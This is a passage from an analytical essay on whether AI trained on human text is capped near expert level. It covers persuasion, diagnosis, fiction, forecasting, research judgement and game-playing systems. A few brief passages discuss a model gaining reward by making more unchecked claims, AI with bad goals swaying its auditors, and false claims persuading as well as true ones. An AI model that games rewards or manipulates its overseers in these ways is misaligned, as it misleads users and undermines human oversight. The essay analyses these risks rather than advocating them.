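| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average. Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

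In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

The systems were ordinary commercial products, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers gave them only written instructions, such as to rely on facts. All were hybrids, and their developers had probably rewarded them for answers people rated highly. That may have made them more persuasive, but there is no sign that the developers rewarded them for changing strangers' opinions.

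These systems beat experts at a task with no known verifier, but the same experiments suggest that the advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved.

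Message for message, then, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion. This result is compatible with the practical ceiling, because a system that only matches experts will beat them in a timed contest if it types fast enough. But the debaters had about six weeks' notice of ten topics, while the AI would have argued about any other topic just as readily.

The effects had also faded when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

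### Hospital cases with a known diagnosis

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. Most medical AI processes all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO instead chooses questions, orders tests, and revises its diagnosis as results come in.

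*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes the design. It used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model with the full case file provides further details and test results only when the doctor or system asks for them. If someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, this model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

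MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In a case that 金 recounts, a patient had fallen repeatedly for months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders and gave a vague answer involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

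On the journal's cases, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was smaller in an earlier study of a different OpenAI model, which was right or close in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

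The journal's cases have published diagnoses, so the model's answers can be scored reliably. But each diagnosis is the one the patient's own doctors reached, often after a specialist had examined a tissue sample, so a system that scored 100% would only have matched those doctors.

The physicians were also generalists working alone, while the cases came from every branch of medicine. In a hospital, a generalist would call a specialist. A model trained on the literature of every specialty can beat any one doctor by combining what different doctors know, as the imitator in the earlier example beat both the lawyer and the physician. Even someone who believes in the strict ceiling expects this. No specialist teams took part, so the 83% doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than the profession as a whole.

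Some of the older cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent cases partly because many of them appeared after the models' cut-off dates.

One result in the early version bears more directly on pretraining. Without any panel of doctors, GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of the cases and o3 diagnosed 78.6%, while the generalist physicians averaged 20%. GPT-4o more than doubled the physicians' score with little of the heavy RL that produced o3, and its medical knowledge came mostly from text. Part of o3's further 29-point gain may have come from RL on medical exam questions, which have answer keys that developers could have used.

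### Fiction in another writer's voice

Fiction has no correct answer to check against. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people from leading American creative-writing programmes and three language models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 people trained as writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with a college education.

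At first the models worked from instructions and examples. Then the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. This fine-tuning was imitation with no verifier or reward, though GPT-4o had already been through ordinary post-training.

The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is

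$$\mathrm{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that the AI passage won about 58% of the time. The results below are given as win rates.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI wins | Fine-tuned AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
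| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers had disliked the prompted models' prose, but fine-tuning reversed their preference. It seems to have worked by removing habits that mark AI writing, such as frequent clichés. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The imitations were no better for authors with more published work, which suggests that fine-tuning on the books mostly drew out an ability GPT-4o already had.

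This is good evidence that imitation can match skilled people in a subject where nobody can write a verifier, but weaker evidence that it can exceed them. The human writers were graduates of good programmes, whereas the model learned from winners of the Nobel and Booker prizes, so it didn't surpass the best people in its data. The task was also to copy someone else's voice, which favours a model trained to imitate, and 450 words is too short to test whether it can sustain a plot.

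### Professional work and forecasts

Professional work includes many tasks that only another professional can grade. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan, from professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. Others in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

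Because the score counts ties in the model's favour, 70.9% doesn't necessarily mean the model was better than the professionals. If graders called half of all comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 75%. The tasks also came with the necessary files and a clear request, which may be why Hong still found, a year later, that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

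Forecasting has a better test, since events eventually show who was right. Forecasters usually receive a Brier score, the average of

$$(p-o)^2$$

where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test *ForecastBench*, gave superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, a score of 0.081 after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The best language model scored 0.101. The institute's trend line had models drawing level around November 2026, with a wide margin of error, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to who is ahead now.

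The best model in 2025 was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had built mainly by scaling up pretraining. It did well in a subject where answers can be checked externally, even though it had little of the reinforcement learning that made o3 strong at mathematics. This is some evidence that learning from human text does not cap AI near human level, although the model still performed worse than the best people.

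### Judging research ideas

Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

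With 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about ten points in either direction. The 60% score is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model tends to prefer the worse item in each pair. But an ability equal to the experts' would probably have shown up. The newer models did no better, even though models released over the same months were proving famous conjectures.

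The labels are themselves opinions, so *TASTE* can show that a model is worse than experts but can't show that it is better.

In the same month, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on research whose results a program could measure. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They could try a method, measure how often the behaviour occurred, and try again. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

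Both studies concern AI safety research, so gaps in the models' subject knowledge alone don't explain the difference. The agents in the second study didn't need good taste, because they could use each measurement to decide which ideas to keep. This process fits Sutton's description of variation, evaluation and selective retention. There is no such feedback on a proposal for a three-year project until someone has done the work.

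In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. METR's evidence on open-ended work is a little more favourable, as Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. However, METR's staff had found no use for the evaluations that models designed.

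These findings are consistent with each other. If a model's success rate rises from 40% to 95% on proofs and from 40% to 55% on research plans, it has improved at both, and the gap between them has grown from zero to 40 percentage points. Such a gap is to be expected after several years in which developers put most of their RL into mathematics and code. It would support the practical ceiling only if the subjects with slower progress stopped improving near expert level.

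### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Developers can also use RL where no verifier exists. They write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a language model decide which of them an answer meets. If criterion i has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a model has to write a letter to a patient starting a blood-thinning drug. The rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about other medicines and 2 for plain language. A letter with the right dose and plain language but no warning gets 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7.

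The rubric replaces the vague question of whether a letter is good with three questions that are easier to answer. A judge model can mark thousands of letters an hour, which no group of doctors could. But the person who wrote the rubric decided in advance what counts. A useful idea that the rubric leaves out earns no marks, and the letter loses marks if that idea takes up room needed for the plain-language point.

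How far developers can trust a model judge depends a good deal on the information it is given. Microsoft used one, o3, to mark the diagnoses. Physicians wrote a five-point scale on which a 4 meant that the core disease was right and treatment would hardly change, and o3 applied it with access to the published answer. Nori and colleagues compared o3's verdicts with those of physicians and found strong agreement, with five disagreements in 112 diagnoses. In four of the five, the physicians thought o3 had been too strict. The team used the judge only for testing, but a developer could use the same setup as a training reward.

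Without a published answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, which may be no better than that of the model it is grading. In 40% of cases, a judge with the best score on *TASTE* would reward the proposal that experts rate lower.

### Do human judges set a ceiling?

Whether rewards from human raters usually lead to a ceiling, as Silver and Sutton claim, depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

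If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and errs at random, training on the judge's verdicts still improves a model, though slowly, and more verdicts help. A majority vote of 101 such judges, each deciding independently, is right about 98% of the time. Random mistakes therefore raise the number of verdicts needed but don't limit how good the model can become.

Now suppose that 60% of judges prefer the worse answer because they share a prejudice. A majority vote among 101 of these judges picks the worse answer about 98% of the time, and RL then trains the model to produce it. Silver and Sutton are right in this case, and adding more judges of the same kind makes the worse answer even more likely to win.

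General readers in the fiction study seem to share a prejudice. They thought the prompted models wrote better than the human writers, while trained writers strongly disagreed. A developer who used general readers' choices as a reward would have pushed the model further towards prose that the trained writers reject. The models may have acquired their clichés in a similar way, although Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test that.

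Persuasion is a more worrying case. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations and found that false claims moved opinion about as much as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. If a developer rewarded a model for conversations that people said taught them something, the model could get more reward by making more claims, even if they were no more accurate.

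But people can often judge what they can't do. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by showing a person about 900 pairs of short video clips and asking which clip in each pair was closer to a backflip. Nobody had to demonstrate the movement or write a formula to score it, and the person couldn't have controlled the robot's joints by hand.

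Judging the merit of a research plan is harder than recognizing a backflip. So the limit Silver and Sutton identified is real, but it is higher in some subjects than in others, and "impenetrable" is too strong. Developers can raise it by choosing better judges, giving them more time, or showing them what happened when someone followed the advice. Showing judges these results is close to the grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend.

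### Could graders recognise superhuman work?

A test has the same problem as a reward if people do the grading. Suppose experts can tell essays apart only up to a quality of 10 on some scale, and anything better looks like a 10. A model will climb in the rankings as it improves from 8 to 10, then appear to stop improving as it goes from 10 to 15. Researchers could easily mistake the limit of the graders' ability to judge quality for a limit of the model.

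How well graders agree with one another gives some idea of how fine a difference they can detect. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. With two equally popular choices, $p_e$ is 0.5. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about the quality of human and prompted AI passages, the trained writers' kappa was 0.41, which corresponds to agreeing about 70% of the time. The general readers' was 0.08, or about 54%. Some of this is honest difference in taste. But if two people agree on the better of two passages barely more often than two coin tosses match, their votes can show which style is more popular and very little about whether one passage is a work of genius.

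Graders can sometimes recognise work better than their own because it comes with reasons they can check step by step, even when they wouldn't have reached the conclusion themselves. *TheoPhysEval* reports that GPT-6 Astra's answers led its physicists to find errors in their own solutions. A doctor who would never have thought of scurvy can see the point of a vitamin C test once someone suggests it.

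That works less well when the reasons are themselves matters of judgement. Models are now better than champion debaters at making a case in text, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with bad goals could sway the people who audit them. Even without bad goals, a model could win a blind comparison by arguing well for a mediocre plan when the expert has a good plan but argues for it badly. High marks from human graders may therefore overstate a model's ability in open-ended work as easily as they understate it.

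Waiting for outcomes avoids both errors but can be slow. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them separately, but the company has given no start date, according to EconoTimes. The results of a fifty-year foreign policy would take decades to observe.

### The score on test 4

Models have beaten experts at several tasks for which their developers probably had no direct way to verify the output. In persuasion, the models won largely because of their speed, and in diagnosis, largely because of their breadth of knowledge. In fiction, the model imitated better writers than the ones it beat. Models were at or below expert level at judging research, where neither speed nor breadth helps much.

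Someone who believed in the practical ceiling might have given this mixture of results a 40% chance, because fast, well-read systems could produce most of it without ever being wiser than people. A believer in the foundation claim might have given it only 60%, having expected more carry-over from mathematics and code than *TASTE* found. The ratio of 1.5 in favour of the foundation claim is small, so the evidence **favours neither**. The ratio would have been considerably higher if an AI persuader had still beaten coached champions at human speed.

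The evidence here can't yet distinguish the strict ceiling from the no-cap claim, because every model in these studies had been through post-training, often with people's ratings as the reward, and nobody has compared a base model with experts in persuasion, diagnosis or research judgement.

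## Do systems built mainly on experience overtake pretrained ones?

Every model that researchers compared with experts in persuasion, diagnosis and fiction had first learned from human text. Sutton predicts that systems built mostly without such text will overtake models like these. The best evidence for his prediction comes from board games, because DeepMind built strong Go programs both with and without training on human games.

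### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, combined imitation, self-play and search. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, and it was right 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and RL made winning moves more likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind used positions from further self-play to train another network to estimate who would win from a given position.

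During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. At each step of the search it picked the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average result of the continuations tried so far that include move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the imitation network's probability that a person would play move a. N is the number of continuations tried from this position, n(a) is the number of those that include move a, and c is a constant.

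Move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players thought it gave the opponent too much territory along the side. They rarely played such a move, so a network trained to predict their moves gave it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. To see how the search could still find it, suppose c is 5 and the most popular move has an average result of 0.2. The unpopular move starts with Q at zero because it is untried. After 10,000 continuations its total is only 0.05, well below 0.2, so the search doesn't try it. After 250,000 the total reaches 0.25, and the search tries it. If the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move.

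The human games helped the search, which worked better with the original imitation network than with the stronger copy trained by RL. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, learned without any human games. It started from random play, and one network supplied both the move probabilities and the forecast of the winner. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, training lowered

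$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. If the network gives a move 5% and the search then spends 60% of its continuations on it, training raises the 5%. The second term is the same kind of loss that a language model has in pretraining, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of from a person. Because the search usually improves on the network's first guess, the target stays ahead of the network.

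DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

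| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master's rating suggests that better methods produced most of the rise in AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Master started from human games but used the same network design, RL and search method as Zero, and it gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investors' announcement by Huang and Lin, therefore seems wrong to credit the whole rise to the removal of human games.

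AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on them, by 89 games to 11. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a system built mainly on experience overtakes a pretrained one. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Master also relied on some board features that people had designed by hand. But it clearly shows that a program can reach the top level of Go without human games.

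AlphaZero (2018) extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It passed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines, after about four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. The training was this short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

In these games the program knows the rules in advance. Sutton thinks the main unsolved problem is that programs lack such knowledge elsewhere. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he said that no AI program learns a model of its world and then plans with it. This is an overstatement, because MuZero (2019), another program from Silver's group, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a model it had learned. Javed's narrower claim, that no program does this with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

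### Games where programs needed people

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the winner is known only after thousands of steps. A program that starts by acting at random almost never builds a working army, so it has little to learn from.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) began by imitating about 971,000 human games, which alone made it better than 84% of players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself then took it above 99.8% of ranked players. The human games remained important during this stage, because DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for drifting too far from human play and rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games. A version trained without human data did very badly.

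OpenAI handled the exploration problem differently in Dota 2, a team game of similar complexity. OpenAI Five started from random play and beat the world champions in April 2019. Its designers still supplied knowledge of the game through the reward, which included small rewards along the way for things such as collecting gold and killing opponents. They also limited the choice of characters.

Minecraft offers a more direct comparison. In 2022 OpenAI pretrained a model on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used RL to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps. The model succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts, while RL from a random start made almost no progress. A year later DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it, learned to collect diamonds with no human examples. Its task was easier in some respects, because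 its designers simplified the controls and made blocks break faster. Even so, the result suggests that when current RL methods can't solve a problem without human data, later ones might.

Diplomacy poses a different and probably more lasting difficulty. Seven players compete for control of Europe and depend on one another's support. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays perfectly can't lose on average, no matter how its opponent plays. There is no such guarantee with seven players, because success depends on what the others expect.

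Driving shows why self-play can fail here. Driving is safe if everyone keeps to the same side, whether left or right. A program that practises only with copies of itself will settle on one side, and has an even chance of picking the side that people use. With ten such conventions, its chance of matching them all is 1 in 1,024.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in practice. The team trained a program called DORA, without human data, to play Diplomacy with no conversation between players. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full seven-player game its strategy didn't work among programs that had learned from people.

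Meta's Cicero, which could negotiate in writing, took the opposite approach in 2022. It learned to predict human messages and moves, and planned moves that stayed fairly close to what people would do. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than once.

A lot of valuable work resembles Diplomacy in this respect. A program could not learn English, contract law or the habits of a particular office through self-play alone. Javed replies in the podcast that an agent could learn human culture by encountering it as part of its experience. That seems right, but an agent that reads a library as part of its experience is also learning from human text. The dispute would then be about when the agent reads and whether it can test what it reads.

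### From AlphaProof to general models

DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text before the system generated about a hundred million proofs of its own. It is therefore a hybrid, though with an unusually large share of checked experience. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

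A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. These results came before Sutton's exception for mathematics, so they count as evidence. But both models had also been trained with a great deal of RL. The comparison suggests that broad pretraining is more useful than AlphaProof's specialised design, but it can't show how a system without pretraining would have done.

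Matrix multiplication comes closer to showing that. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, treated the search for shorter methods as a game and learned to play it without human examples. It found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In May 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for ordinary and complex numbers.

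AlphaEvolve uses pretrained language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It improved on an experience-first system at the problem DeepMind had designed that system to solve, though AlphaEvolve had the advantage of three more years of research and faster hardware.

Claude, another general language model, resolved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026 and worked with Alpöge on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hybrids lead in mathematics, and no system built mainly on experience has a comparable result.

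### Unfamiliar games and robots

Language models have read about chess, StarCraft and the Olympiad. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes that advantage by using new video games without instructions. The player must work out from the screen what each action does and what the goal is.

Small learning programs did better than language models in the 2025 preview. The winner of its competition, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%, while leading language models scored close to zero. StochasticGoose used a small image-processing network that learned, while playing, which actions would change the screen, and then tried those more often.

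The full version appeared in March 2026, when people could solve all of its games and the best language models scored below 1%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI uses and squares the result. If a person finishes a level in 20 actions and an AI takes 200, the AI gets 1% for that level. The formula also lowers the scores of programs that learn by trial and error, because they need many trials. The leading developers have released much stronger models since March, so these early scores don't show which kind of system is ahead now.

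The preview result is still the best recent evidence for Sutton's point about adapting to surprises. StochasticGoose, a program with no knowledge of the world, beat models trained on trillions of tokens because it could change its parameters as it played. But it can only play such games, and its score was low.

In robotics, programs trained by experience are best at fast physical skills. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift by RL in a simulator, then corrected the simulator with a little data from real flights. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had no demonstrations from human pilots, and they couldn't have described their thumb movements precisely enough to teach it.

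General language models can now also control robots, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is far below a champion's skill, but it is still surprising, because text prediction would seem a poor preparation for moving a body.

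These results measure different things. Swift beats champions at one skill in the real world, while a general language model can write software and solve physics problems. One robot can also combine both methods, with a language model choosing the next step and a controller trained by RL keeping the robot upright. Such a robot's success would support the foundation claim only if the pretrained part did something that experience alone couldn't do as well.

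### Self-play that begins with a language model

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues tried to extend AlphaZero's approach from games to reasoning. Their model writes programming puzzles and then solves them, so its RL needs no problems written by people. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. The model is given two of these and must work out the third, and a computer runs the program to check the answer.

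The model also gets a reward for inventing good puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, this reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.875 for a puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts, and zero for one that it always or never solves. The puzzles therefore get harder as the model improves, much as a self-taught Go program's opponent gets stronger.

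Despite its title, "Absolute Zero" starts from Qwen models pretrained on trillions of tokens. The same self-play raised average scores in mathematics and code by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. This is another case in which a better base model gained more from RL. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better overall than similar models trained on problems people had selected.

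*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to problems without a program to check the answers. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each several times and treats its most common answer as correct. Scores rose at first. But as the questions became harder, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A Go program doesn't have this problem, because the rules always determine who won.

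Both projects begin with training on human text, so neither tests whether systems built mainly on experience overtake pretrained ones. They do test whether RL needs a supply of problems written by people, and it apparently doesn't when a computer can check the answers. That weakens one argument for the practical ceiling, because a hybrid can keep generating suitable training problems after people run out of them.

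### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind to build a system that learns without human data. According to Fortune (2026), many people saw him as one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning, which he argued was the only way for AI to surpass human knowledge. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn describes this as Europe's largest seed investment ever (*Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, 2026).

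Huang and Lin describe the planned system as a "superlearner" with no pretraining or imitation. They expect it to discover everything from basic movement to new mathematics through the consequences of its own actions. Another investor, Index Ventures, states the underlying belief more strongly in *The Superlearner* (2026), saying that human knowledge is itself the ceiling on intelligence.

The company's method is to build simulated worlds, which it calls crucibles. According to FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026), these are about as large as online multiplayer games, with simulated physics and millions of interacting agents. Silver and his co-founder Lasse Espeholt hope that simple goals will lead the agents to invent trade, communication and tools. They plan to prove the approach in simulation before using agents in the real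 world.

Three of the co-founders who joined later had worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how hard it is to train agents without human examples. A world with millions of agents may help, because agents of equal ability give one another suitable opponents from the start. But the agents still wouldn't learn human conventions. Any language they develop won't be English, so someone will have to teach them English or translate.

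Ineffable had published no paper, test result or demonstration by 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026). Its training cluster had been running only since June. Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reported that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.

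### Oak Lab and continual learning

Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The company aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the company's algorithms learn from each experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data.

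The founders admit that the energy target is out of reach for now. Javed says that just holding a trillion parameters in today's memory chips would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects a hundredfold improvement in ten years, equivalent to doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a design that needs 2,000 watts now would meet the target in ten years.

Their more immediate aim is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its parameters while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where training on something new damages what a network already knows. One step of training changes each parameter $w_i$ according to

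$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

where L is the loss and $\alpha_i$ is the step size. Training programs commonly set the step sizes by a fixed formula. Sutton wants the system to learn a separate one for each parameter, so that those holding useful old knowledge hardly move while others adapt quickly. If two parameters have the same slope but step sizes of 0.1 and 0.000001, a new example changes the first 100,000 times as much as the second.

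Networks that train for a long time can also lose the ability to learn. Sutton's group addressed this with continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces some little-used units with new, random ones. Their 2024 paper in *Nature* reported success at image recognition and at controlling a simulated ant. Sutton says in the podcast that forgetting is "totally curable". His confidence is premature, because these tests were tiny in scale compared with a language model.

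Companies that use language models are working on the same problem, starting from pretrained models. In the September 2026 discussion that Patel hosted, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said, by 张's account, that Cursor checks its Composer model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. O'Neill also said that models begin to lose general abilities after a few hundred small fine-tuning updates. RL changes the parameters less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge.

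Javed accepts that Composer learns continually but finds the method inefficient because it pools data from thousands of users, so a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. He thinks Oak Lab's algorithms could also work for language models, but only for a new model trained with them from the start.

If they do work there, hybrids would gain the ability that Sutton thinks they most lack. That would support his view of continual learning but weaken his forecast that hybrids will lose. Oak Lab has not released an agent to compare with hybrids, and its earlier papers test only parts of the design.

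Silver and Sutton also disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Sutton argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and that "any simulation of it is microscopic". Javed objects to simulators because human engineers must keep correcting them, and would rather have the agent learn its own simulator. Silver's company, Ineffable, was advertising for an engineer of simulated universes in September. If its agents fail outside their simulated worlds, that will support Sutton's objection to simulation. If they succeed, that will count against his objection but still favour learning without human text.

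### How long a fair test needs

In October 2026 Silver predicted strong evidence for his approach within about a year. FutureSearch's median date for a first public result is now 15 November 2027, three months earlier than its previous estimate. It still gives a 25% chance that Ineffable will have published no headline result by the end of 2028, partly because Silver predicted progress without promising to publish it.

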